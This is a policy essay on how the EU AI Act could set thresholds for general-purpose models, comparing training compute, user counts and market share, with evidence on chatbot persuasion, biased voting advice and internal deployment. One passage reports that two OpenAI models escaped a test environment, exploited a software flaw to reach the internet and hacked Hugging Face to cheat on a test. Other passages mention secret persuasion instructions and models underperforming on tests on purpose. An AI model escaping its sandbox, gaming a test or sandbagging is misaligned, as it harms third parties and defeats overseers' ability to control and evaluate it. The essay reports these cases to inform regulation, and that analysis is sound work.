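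For each indicator, the supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the sample's exposures therefore scores 200 for size. If it scores 300, 150, 250 and 100 in the other categories, its overall score is the average, 200. (The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500, so a bank that dominates one service such as custody doesn't get an extreme total.)

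A score of 130 puts a bank on the list. Above that, the supervisors sort banks into buckets, which determine how much extra capital the bank must hold as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets:

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The bank in the example would have to hold an extra 1%. The supervisors try to keep the top bucket empty, so that its larger surcharge deters the biggest banks from growing further. They can use their judgement to adjust a result in exceptional cases, but results depend mostly on the numbers.

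Every indicator is in effect a market share. The method uses many definitions of the market rather than one. Its weakness, as with any relative measure, is that all the scores would stay the same if every bank in the sample doubled in size.

### What a score for models would need

A similar score for general-purpose models might look like this:

| Bank category | Possible equivalent for a model | Data the regulator would need |
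|---|---|---|
| Size | Monthly users and queries | Counts from every important host, for every important model |
| Interconnectedness | Apps and other models built on it | Declarations from app makers and from developers who adapt or distil the model |
| Substitutability | How quickly businesses could replace it | Switching tests, and rivals' spare computing capacity |
| Complexity | Autonomy and access to tools | Evaluations under the same test conditions |
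| Cross-border activity | Countries and critical sectors that use it | Providers' disclosures and the register of high-risk systems |

Some of this information would be easy to collect. Stanford CRFM proposed in 2023 that every provider disclose the channels through which it distributes a model and the member states where it offers it, and judged the cost of both to be minimal. The regulator could use the list of channels to identify which hosts to ask for user numbers. Substitutability would be much harder to measure, since few companies know how long switching models would take until they try it. The regulator could ask a sample of them to run their products on a backup model for a day.

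The larger problem is the denominator. To calculate one model's share of all queries, the Commission would need figures for the other models too, in comparable units. A query that asks for a synonym should hardly count the same as one that sets an agent to work for six hours. Banks, by contrast, already report their exposures in money, under common accounting rules, to supervisors who can demand corrections.

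An average would also understate some risks. Suppose an unreleased frontier model scored 4,000 out of 10,000 for autonomy and access to tools and zero in the other four categories. Its overall score would be 800, below the 1,000 of a popular but ordinary model with 10% in every category. The score could therefore help the Commission weigh "impact" when it designates a model, but the Commission would need a separate way to designate models with dangerous capabilities.

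Buckets are easier to adapt for duties that can increase in steps, as when a bank holds another half a percentage point of capital. A regulator could vary how often an outside auditor examines a model, or how much notice the provider must give before withdrawing it. Protection of a model's weights against theft is harder to divide into steps, because a provider can't sensibly protect only half of them.

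## Whether user thresholds capture risks to democratic participation

A regulator could use a score like the one for banks to compare how widely people use different models, but it would still need a reason to think that wide use causes harm. One common reason is that a chatbot with millions of users might affect elections.

Voting is only part of democratic participation, which includes at least five activities:

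- getting accurate information about parties, policies and how to vote;
- forming a view without covert influence;
- debating with other people;
- voting;
- standing for office.

AI can harm one aspect of democratic participation without harming the others. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may lose their vote even if their opinions stay the same. A candidate may withdraw after someone spreads a fake sexual picture of them, even if hardly anyone believes it is real.

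### The argument for counting users

The case for protecting democracy with a user threshold has four steps:

1. A model influences each of its users a little.
2. These small influences add up as the number of users grows.
3. The number of users therefore shows which models are dangerous.
4. The duties that follow from crossing the threshold reduce the harm.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues make a detailed case for the first three steps. They argue that chatbots shape which information people see and how they see it, which gradually affects what each user knows and believes. When very many people use the same model, these individual effects become an effect on society. The usual cause is bias, a tendency to select information or frame a discussion in a particular way. Their examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks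 about it and one that gives misleading answers about climate change.

On this account, harm requires neither misuse nor an advanced model, because any reasonably capable language model can be biased. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think the harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how many people already use these models, as the study doesn't measure any change in public opinion. They also propose reach as one criterion among several, so their proposal doesn't depend on the strongest form of the third step.

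### How far a chatbot can change one person's mind

A chatbot can influence one person quite strongly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had written conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

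The debaters moved people 8.3 points towards their side, compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and, in a later experiment, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

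AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI models wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

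Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one the year before.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to a discussion with a persuader, which is different from opening a chatbot to plan a holiday. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

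- The first group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the participant's view.

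Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect would equal about 1 percentage point and the open effect about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

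The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it raise the subject, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added news stories and suggested questions about economics.

More exposure to the chatbot's arguments didn't move opinions further either. Velez and colleagues grouped participants by how many openings they were likely to give the chatbot, which they predicted from earlier conversations. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign of a growing effect. These results count against the gradual influence that Röttger and colleagues describe, although eight weeks is a short time and the chatbot argued about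 only one policy.

A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to the bias that Röttger and colleagues have in mind. Participants were paid to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer may therefore have about five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks and about half the effect of an open attempt to persuade, though the comparison is rough because the topics differed.

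The first step of the argument is therefore right about passing remarks, but discussing politics with a chatbot can have a larger effect than that step assumes.

### When small influences add up

If most of the influence comes from political conversations, the total effect depends on how many people have them. For a single political question, a rough estimate is:

net number of people who change sides = users × share who discuss the question × net share of those who change sides

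Suppose Lark has 60 million users and 1% of them discuss a coming referendum with it. If its biased answers move a net 5% of those people to the No side, 30,000 people change sides. Suppose a voting-advice website has only 2 million users, but all of them use it to discuss the referendum. With the same bias, it moves 100,000 people, more than three times as many as Lark, with a thirtieth of the users.

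The 1% is an assumption, but political conversations do seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. Conversations about elections or voting made up roughly 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%. If each of Lark's 60 million users had ten conversations a week, 0.01% of those conversations would still be 60,000 requests for voting advice.

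A chatbot's effects on individual users add up only if they favor the same side. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued for the policy with its opponents and against it with its supporters. If the two groups had been equally large and equally easy to persuade, many people could have changed sides without affecting the result of a vote. A biased chatbot that pushes everyone in the same direction is more worrying.

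A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side. If 1% of Lark's 60 million users changed sides as a result, that would be 600,000 people, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. However, they chose basic income as their topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a heated campaign. A company might achieve more by training its model to persuade, which they did not test. But it would also risk losing customers, since participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

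### Whether the most popular models are the most harmful

Tests of voting advice and news answers give little reason to think that popular models are also the most biased or inaccurate. The third step would be convincing if they were.

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. It compared the results with those of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established Dutch voting aids that match people's views with party positions.

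The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the same two parties, Geert Wilders' PVV on the right and GroenLinks-PvdA on the left, took first place in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If each had the same number of profiles and every profile fitted its own party best, an accurate tool would put one of these two parties first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never put some parties first, including the Christian Democratic CDA, even when a profile exactly matched the party's views.

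The authority's test is good evidence that the chatbots gave poor advice, and it also shows how influence can partly cancel out. One voter who followed the advice might move from a centre-left party to GroenLinks-PvdA while another moved from a centre-right party to the PVV. The balance between left and right could then stay the same while smaller and more central parties lost votes. But the authority used invented voters, so the test doesn't show how many real people asked for such advice or followed it. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots put first much less often, narrowly won the election.

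In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested widely used language models with a candidate test from the 2022 general election. They found a general political bias and a tendency to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The models came out as centrist or left of centre. A chatbot's number of EU users does not show whether it has either bias, and a regulator would have to test for them separately in each country, because a chatbot that treats Danish parties unfairly may treat Dutch ones quite differently.

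The evidence on news is broader. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Significant problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

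Contentious questions tended to produce worse answers. Leaving aside problems with sources, the journalists found significant problems in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Differences between assistants were large too:

| Assistant | Answers with at least one significant problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% |
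| Copilot | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 36% |
| Perplexity | 30% |

ChatGPT was much more popular than Copilot, yet the two did almost equally badly. Most of Gemini's problems concerned sources, problems of a kind that an audit could identify but a user count could not.

These figures are now rather old, and in the BBC's own tests the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in the first round to 37% in this one. The judges also worked for broadcasters whose journalism competes with the assistants, and they told the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible. Still, they used the same criteria for every assistant. The EBU also cites a survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, got news from AI assistants every week.

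A false answer about a polling station's closing time can stop someone from voting without changing their political views. For this kind of harm, the number of people affected grows with the number who ask. A regulator that wanted to reduce it quickly would start with popular assistants, but would still have to test whether their answers were accurate.

### A few operators who reach many people

A campaign can influence many voters through a model that hardly anyone uses directly. The 19 canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. A group with API access could start that many conversations in a day and appear in the provider's figures as one customer.

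Voters who reply to the group's messages should arguably count as users too, but the group would have to report them, and a covert operation wouldn't. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations. They also note practical limits, since the group has to get past platforms' checks for fake accounts and strangers may not want to discuss tax policy for 15 minutes.

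When the risk to democratic participation comes from manipulation, a model's ability to persuade matters more than how many people use it. A capability threshold therefore suits this risk better than a user threshold, especially as the Code of Practice already covers harmful manipulation.

### People who never use the model

Other people encounter AI only as readers or viewers. The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports 192 posts containing AI-generated images or videos in the first ten days of monitoring a Dutch election campaign in early 2026. It also reports that 90% of the AI-generated campaign content had no label. A user count would include only the campaign workers who made the posts. The figures don't show how many of the posts misled anyone, since political parties can also use AI to make harmless images.

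AI-written text is harder to recognise and may do more damage to debate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. If one person uses AI to run a thousand accounts that all oppose a new housing development, other people may greatly overestimate the opposition and waste time arguing with software.

A single hostile person with an image generator may be enough to deter someone from standing for office, whether the tool has 5,000 users or 50 million. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, reports that AI-generated sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, have spread widely on some of the largest platforms. A woman who expects such pictures of herself might reasonably decide against standing for her local council.

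A threshold based on the platform's audience does better in these cases, because the largest platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act cover content that spreads through them, whoever made it. According to Quaritsch's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, Romanian intelligence services found a coordinated campaign with more than 25,000 accounts on TikTok around the November 2024 presidential election. Quaritsch does not attribute the campaign to AI, but TikTok would have had the same duties even if an AI model with only one user had written every post.

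### A service that matters in one country

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is higher than the population of every member state except Germany, France, Italy and Spain. If all of the Netherlands' roughly 18 million people used a Dutch chatbot every month, it could affect every voter in a Dutch election but would reach only 40% of the threshold.

The gap is wider in local elections. In February 2026, local news outlets reported that AI voting aids for the Dutch municipal elections had given voters wrong information and recommended parties that weren't standing. One of these tools, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), the interior minister did not know how many people had used the tools, and said that no Dutch authority had the power to act against voting aids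 that gave unreliable advice. The maker of keus.nl took it offline voluntarily.

A threshold based on average use over six months is also too slow for an election campaign. A provider can launch a voting aid in January, advise half a town by March and close it before having to publish user numbers.

A rule based on purpose suits these tools better than a user threshold. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that the AI Act treats systems as high-risk if people use them to influence how others vote, regardless of how many users they have. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants systems that give voting advice to meet the high-risk requirements. But the July 2026 amendments postponed those requirements, and it is less clear that they would cover a general chatbot that gives voting advice only when asked.

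### Whether the duties reduce the harm

Even when a threshold covers the right model, it helps voters only if it requires the provider to do something useful. Röttger and colleagues concluded that most commitments in the third draft of the Code of Practice were general enough to cover risks from wide use. A provider could, for instance, report tests for political bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the final Code, however, the provider might well conclude that ordinary bias is not a systemic risk.

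The Digital Services Act offers a better test of whether such duties work, because its list of risks includes elections. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the advocacy groups Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy, compares the first two rounds of published risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. It finds no substantive progress on elections between the two rounds.

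Most of the companies blamed hostile outsiders and paid little attention to how their own ranking systems might distort debate. They listed many countermeasures but gave no baseline figures or measurable results, so no one outside the companies could tell whether the measures worked. Liberties and EPD gave Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the lowest of five grades on this point. The groups judged published reports, so a company that protected an election well but described its work badly would get a poor grade.

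Official reviews don't resolve the question either. The European Board for Digital Services' second annual report on systemic risks, published in July 2026, describes the companies' measures without singling out any as good practice or judging whether the companies comply with the law. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments more critically.

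Quaritsch reviewed elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and found a similar lack of evidence. TikTok said it had banned more than 26,000 accounts in a network during the Romanian election. The platforms generally described their measures as effective, but journalists and civil society groups found problems such as mislabelled political content and fake candidate accounts. The public data was too incomplete to show whether these failures broke the law. When Quaritsch wrote, the Commission had opened proceedings over elections against X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, but had not published a decision in any of them.

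The ACM, the Dutch regulator for digital services, handled 26 reports during the October 2025 election, according to its *Terugblik op de invulling van de Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) rol*. It received only two during the municipal elections of March 2026, and saw no sign that online platforms had endangered the vote. This is mildly reassuring, but few people may know where to report a problem, and the ACM wants to encourage more reports. People had also used keus.nl for these elections, and a Dutch voting aid could never have reached 45 million users.

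The Act has produced risk reports, contacts between regulators and platforms, and several investigations. There is much less evidence that it has made any election fairer. Such an effect would be hard to prove even if the duties worked well, because nobody can know how the Polish election would have gone without them. But the companies could publish how often voters saw false information before and after a change to the platform. ChatGPT's risk-assessment duties start only in January 2027, so there is no record yet for a designated chatbot.

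### The best reply

Supporters of user thresholds can accept most of these criticisms if they claim only that popularity identifies which models a regulator should check first, not which are most dangerous. Suppose a regulator can audit only one of two chatbots. The first has 50 million users, and its bias changes the votes of 0.5% of them, or 250,000 people. The second has a bias ten times as strong but only 500,000 users, so it changes 25,000 votes. A regulator that knew only the user counts would do better to audit the first.

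Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, across digital content in general, the number of people who see something varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more for mass influence. This is probably the best evidence for counting users. It applies most clearly when comparing general chatbots that people use in similar ways, and less well when comparing a general chatbot with a voting aid.

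A threshold of 45 million users is also politically neutral, because it applies equally to left-wing and right-wing chatbots. If the Commission had to find a chatbot biased before imposing any duties, officials would be deciding which political answers were acceptable before a proper audit. Röttger and colleagues warn that a focus on bias could make the rules more contentious in some places.

After designation, auditors and researchers can look for the bias. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could detect a change by repeatedly asking the same questions. Outsiders could do this for any chatbot, but designation allows a deeper investigation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's risk assessment could go as far back as the model's training data. Verfassungsblog expects designated companies to evaluate how their chatbots summarise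 sources, which might expose problems like those the EBU found.

This reply justifies a user threshold for popular chatbots if the audits are good, but it gives little support for a user threshold on the other routes. The table uses an assumed threshold of 45 million EU users and counts people who use a model or chatbot separately from people who use the platform where its output appears.

| Route to harm | Counting the model's or chatbot's users | Counting the platform's users |
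|---|---|---|
| Biased or false answers from a very popular chatbot | Catches it | Catches it only if the chatbot is part of a large platform |
| A company secretly makes its popular chatbot favour one side | Catches it in part, because someone still has to detect the change | Catches it in part, if the chatbot is part of a large platform |
| A chatbot dominant in a smaller country | Misses it | Misses it, unless a large platform hosts the chatbot |
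| A voting aid that exists for a few weeks | Misses it | Misses it |
| A few operators hold conversations with many voters | Misses it | Catches it in part, mainly in public discussions on large platforms |
| AI-made campaign posts or fake supporters | Misses them | Catches them in part |
| Fake sexual pictures that deter candidates | Misses them | Catches them in part |

A lower national threshold would deal with one of these gaps. If the law covered any chatbot used by 10% of the people in a single member state, the threshold would be about 1.8 million users in the Netherlands and fewer than 60,000 in Malta. A very small company might therefore have to pay for an annual audit designed for companies the size of Google. A regulator could avoid this by giving small companies a much lighter duty, such as testing their chatbots' answers about parties and voting procedures before each national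 election.

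## What is gained and lost with each threshold

A short election test for small chatbots would add a lighter set of duties to EU law alongside those of the AI Act's upper tier. Legislators could go further and write separate duties for each kind of threshold, or keep a single numerical threshold. The choice depends partly on how compute, users and market share compare on the same practical questions.

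| Question | Training compute | Number of users | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the regulator know it? | Around the start of the main training run | Some months after release, or earlier as a forecast | After release, once it has figures for rival models |
| Who can check it? | The regulator, with help from cloud companies | Mainly the companies that offer the model; surveys give a rough check | Only a regulator with data on the whole market |
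| How can a provider game it? | Distil a larger model, or use more compute for each answer | Spread users over several models | Argue that the market is wider |
| How fast does it go out of date? | The threshold within a year or two | The threshold slowly, a model's count within weeks | The threshold slowly, the market definition faster |
| Which risks does it track? | Misuse of advanced capabilities, loss of control | Biased or false answers to many people | Shared errors, dependence on one supplier |
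| Whom does it burden? | Anyone who can pay for a large training run | Popular services, including small companies that grow fast | Mostly incumbents |

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures in a similar way in 2024, but not market share. They rated compute's correlation with risk "medium". They rated the correlation for number of users "high for some risks; low for other risks", which fits the evidence on elections fairly well. They also rated users as easy to count and the count as hard to manipulate. They called their ratings a first pass, and these last two seem too generous. A company can easily count the users of its own chatbot, but counting the users of one model may require reports from hundreds of other companies.

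### Early notice and evidence of use

Suppose a company starts training a model in January and releases it in June. By August, 10 million people in the EU use it, and the regulator adds up the figures in September. The regulator hears about the model around the start of January under a compute threshold, but eight months later under a user threshold, when people have already used the model for three months.

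Three months is far too long if the model can help someone break into hospital computers. If its answers about pensions are slanted, the company can still correct them in September, but that is too late for people who voted in July.

But the regulator learns nothing about use from the notice in January. The number of operations would be the same whether the company planned a free chatbot for the whole EU or a tool for its own programmers. Heim and Koessler argue that people will probably use more capable models more widely, so compute is also an indirect sign of future reach. It is a weak sign, because a company may give most of its customers a small, cheap model.

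Erben and colleagues suggest that companies notify the regulator when they allocate the chips, when training ends and when the model is final. A fourth notice, when the model passes a certain number of users, would fill the gap with fairly little effort for a model that its developer offers directly.

### Checking and gaming the figures

A regulator also has to find models whose developers report nothing. For large training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keeping a database of large computing clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. They doubt that such checks could be comprehensive without new laws or international agreements. A popular chatbot is easier to notice because anyone can see it in the app stores. A user count may be less precise than a compute figure, but it may also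 be harder to hide unless a company quietly runs a renamed copy of an open model.

Each measure gives providers a reason to arrange their work to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute encourages developers to find training methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Distillation is an obvious candidate. Heim and Koessler are less worried. They argue that a company can't simply cut its training compute without making the model worse, whereas it can lower a test score on purpose. Their claim about compute holds as long as the training method stays the same.

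A provider trying to stay below a user threshold would more likely spread its users over several models than turn people away, because turning them away would lose it customers. To escape a market-share threshold, it would only need to persuade the regulator to define the market more broadly.

The compute threshold goes out of date fastest. Erben and colleagues describe two ways it could fail altogether. Developers might keep improving old models with later training that adds little to their total compute. Alternatively, efficiency might improve faster than training runs grow, in which case the regulator would have to lower the threshold and perhaps exempt older models by date. A user threshold doesn't have this problem, because the number of people who live in the EU changes slowly.

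A compute threshold also protects small companies less than its defenders suggest. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out staff and experiments. They also cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP excludes a university laboratory but can still cover a start-up with decent investors. A user threshold could cover a company with ten employees and one very popular app. A market-share threshold mostly burdens incumbents, but it could also cover a start-up that is the first company in a tiny market.

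### Five models under three thresholds

Applying the thresholds to particular models shows most clearly how they differ. The table uses the current compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a user threshold of 10 million monthly users in the EU across all hosts, and a market-reach threshold of 20% of all use of general-purpose models in the EU. The last two thresholds are assumptions, and so are the figures for every model except DeepSeek-V3.

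| Model | Compute | Users | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely deployed frontier model | In (3 × 10^26 FLOP) | In (60 million) | In (25%) |
| Frontier model used only inside its developer | In, if the Act applies (3 × 10^26 FLOP) | Out (2,000 employees) | Out (almost none) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Out (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) | Unknown | Probably out |
| Small open-weight model in 400 apps | Out (2 × 10^23 FLOP) | In, if the apps report (20 million) | Out (8%) |
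| Model used only by one government | Out (5 × 10^23 FLOP) | Out (20,000 officials) | Out (almost none) |

Only the widely deployed frontier model is an easy case.

**DeepSeek-V3** is an open-weight language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek, it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

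6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the AI Act's threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Erben and colleagues are clear that only the active parameters count.

DeepSeek's hardware provides a rough check on the estimate. Erben and colleagues mention that DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100. If each chip had a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and achieved 20% to 60% of it, the run would have taken one to three months. Large training runs normally take about that long, so the estimate looks sound.

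DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3. If later training took about 20% of R1's total compute, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold.

Millions of people used DeepSeek's models in 2025, but there seems to be no public figure for V3's users in the EU. Even DeepSeek's own count would leave out people who used V3 through other companies, which could run the model themselves because its weights were public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether V3 would have passed 10 million users, or even 5 million.

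Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as cases where a developer got the same capabilities with less compute. V3 is a better objection to a fixed compute threshold than any hypothetical model, because it exists and could have entered the AI Act's upper tier only if the Commission had judged its capabilities or impact directly.

The small open-weight model was trained with a fiftieth of the compute that triggers the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Each of the 400 apps built on it has 50,000 users, and the developer may not know that most of the apps exist. If the model mixes up the doses of two medicines, all 400 apps may repeat the error. A user threshold would cover this model, but the current duties would fit it poorly, since protecting its weights against theft is pointless when anyone can download them.

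The government model helps 20,000 officials assess claims for housing benefit. Suppose 3 million people receive the resulting decisions. They don't count as users, because Röttger and colleagues exclude people who only receive an automated decision. A market-share threshold would cover the model only if the regulator defined the market as software for assessing benefit claims in that country, where the model's share would be 100%.

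If a company sold the model to the ministry, the company would probably have placed it on the market. The Commission's examples of doing so, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include supplying a physical copy and copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. If the ministry built the model itself, it is less clear whether the model has been placed on the market. A public authority can be a provider, but supplying a model on the market requires a commercial activity. The Act's exclusion for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes does not cover housing benefit.

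A rule about how the model is used fits this case better than any of the three thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommend such rules to address bias and discrimination in public services, in addition to rules for models. The AI Act's high-risk rules, now postponed, cover decisions about public benefits.

### Can the AI Act apply without a public release?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They did it to cheat on the test. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*), so a model with no customers had damaged another company.

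Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model escapes the Act by staying in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the legal argument in detail, and its most convincing version has three steps:

1. A company that wants a model to do useful work connects it to tools, data and an interface. The model is then part of an AI system.
2. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
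3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties for models then apply.

The third step is the weakest because it relies on a recital. The recital also makes an exception for a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, therefore answers "Generally, no" on whether the Act applies to internal use.

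The two readings differ less than they seem to, because Weil accepts that both conditions must hold for the exception to apply. If a laboratory's internal model writes much of the code for its next chatbot, the model is arguably essential to a product. If it assesses employees for promotion, it affects their rights. The exception would cover a model that tidies the company's meeting notes, but people aren't worried about that kind of model.

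A laboratory might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo turns to EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research as work that develops a product or improves its production.

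On that reading, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not one that speeds up work on next year's commercial model. The comparison with chemicals is a little strained, and Pistillo also notes that EU data protection law treats scientific research broadly, including applied and privately funded work. Still, the word "sole" makes it hard to exempt a model that helps build products.

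Location may be a better defence. If a Californian company lets only its Californian staff use the model, it has not obviously put anything into service in the EU. The Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, so the company might be covered if it sent the model's research results to staff in Dublin. But that provision refers to systems, not models, and Pistillo regards the whole question of internal use as open.

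The case for applying the Act seems fairly strong when staff in the EU use an internal model to build products, and weak when a foreign laboratory keeps the model in its own country for experiments. This matters most for the compute threshold, the only one of the three that would capture an internal model. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, so even a model that is later released can spend a long time without public users.

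### Ways of combining thresholds

The next table shows how many of the five models each rule would place in a higher tier. It assumes that the Act covers the internal model and that the 400 apps report their users. Where the table gives a range, the higher figure applies if DeepSeek-V3 had more than 10 million EU users or, under the filter, if it passed the capability tests.

| Rule | Models with heavier duties | Number |
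|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Widely deployed, internal | 2 |
| Users alone | Widely deployed, small open-weight, perhaps DeepSeek-V3 | 2–3 |
| Market share alone | Widely deployed | 1 |
| Any of the three ("or") | Widely deployed, internal, small open-weight, perhaps DeepSeek-V3 | 3–4 |
| All three ("and") | Widely deployed | 1 |
| A filter at 10^24 FLOP, then capability tests | Widely deployed, internal, perhaps DeepSeek-V3 | 2–3 |
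| Separate triggers for separate duties | The same as "or", but with fewer duties each | 3–4 |

The government model is in none of these tiers.

**An "or" rule** keeps the early notice that a compute threshold provides and also covers the popular models that it misses. But more companies face the full set of duties, some of which will do nothing about the risk that brought their model into the tier.

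**An "and" rule** costs everyone little but gives up early notice. A model can't meet the rule until it has users, so the widely deployed frontier model would stay in the ordinary tier during training, testing and its first months on the market. That is a lot to give up for a smaller tier. The rule might suit an expensive duty that matters only once a model is both powerful and popular, such as a yearly outside audit of its effect on public debate.

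**A filter followed by evaluation** uses a simple measurement to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that regulators should reserve heavier ones for models that do badly on a better measure. One of their examples from other fields is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and studies the risk in detail only if it does. A company could also drop precautions that the evaluation showed to be unnecessary.

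The first step, a compute filter, takes little effort, so the regulator can set the threshold low. At 10^24 FLOP, it would catch DeepSeek-V3, which might have passed the capability tests when it was new but would be far from the frontier today. It would also catch many harmless models. In 2024 Heim and Koessler called a threshold in this range "very cautious".

The second step needs tests that stay useful. In the Joint Research Centre's study on capability benchmarks, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) recommend a group of experts from several fields to oversee the choice of tests, an update every six months, and measures against companies that underperform on purpose. The second step also needs judgement. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices about testing visible without dictating them.

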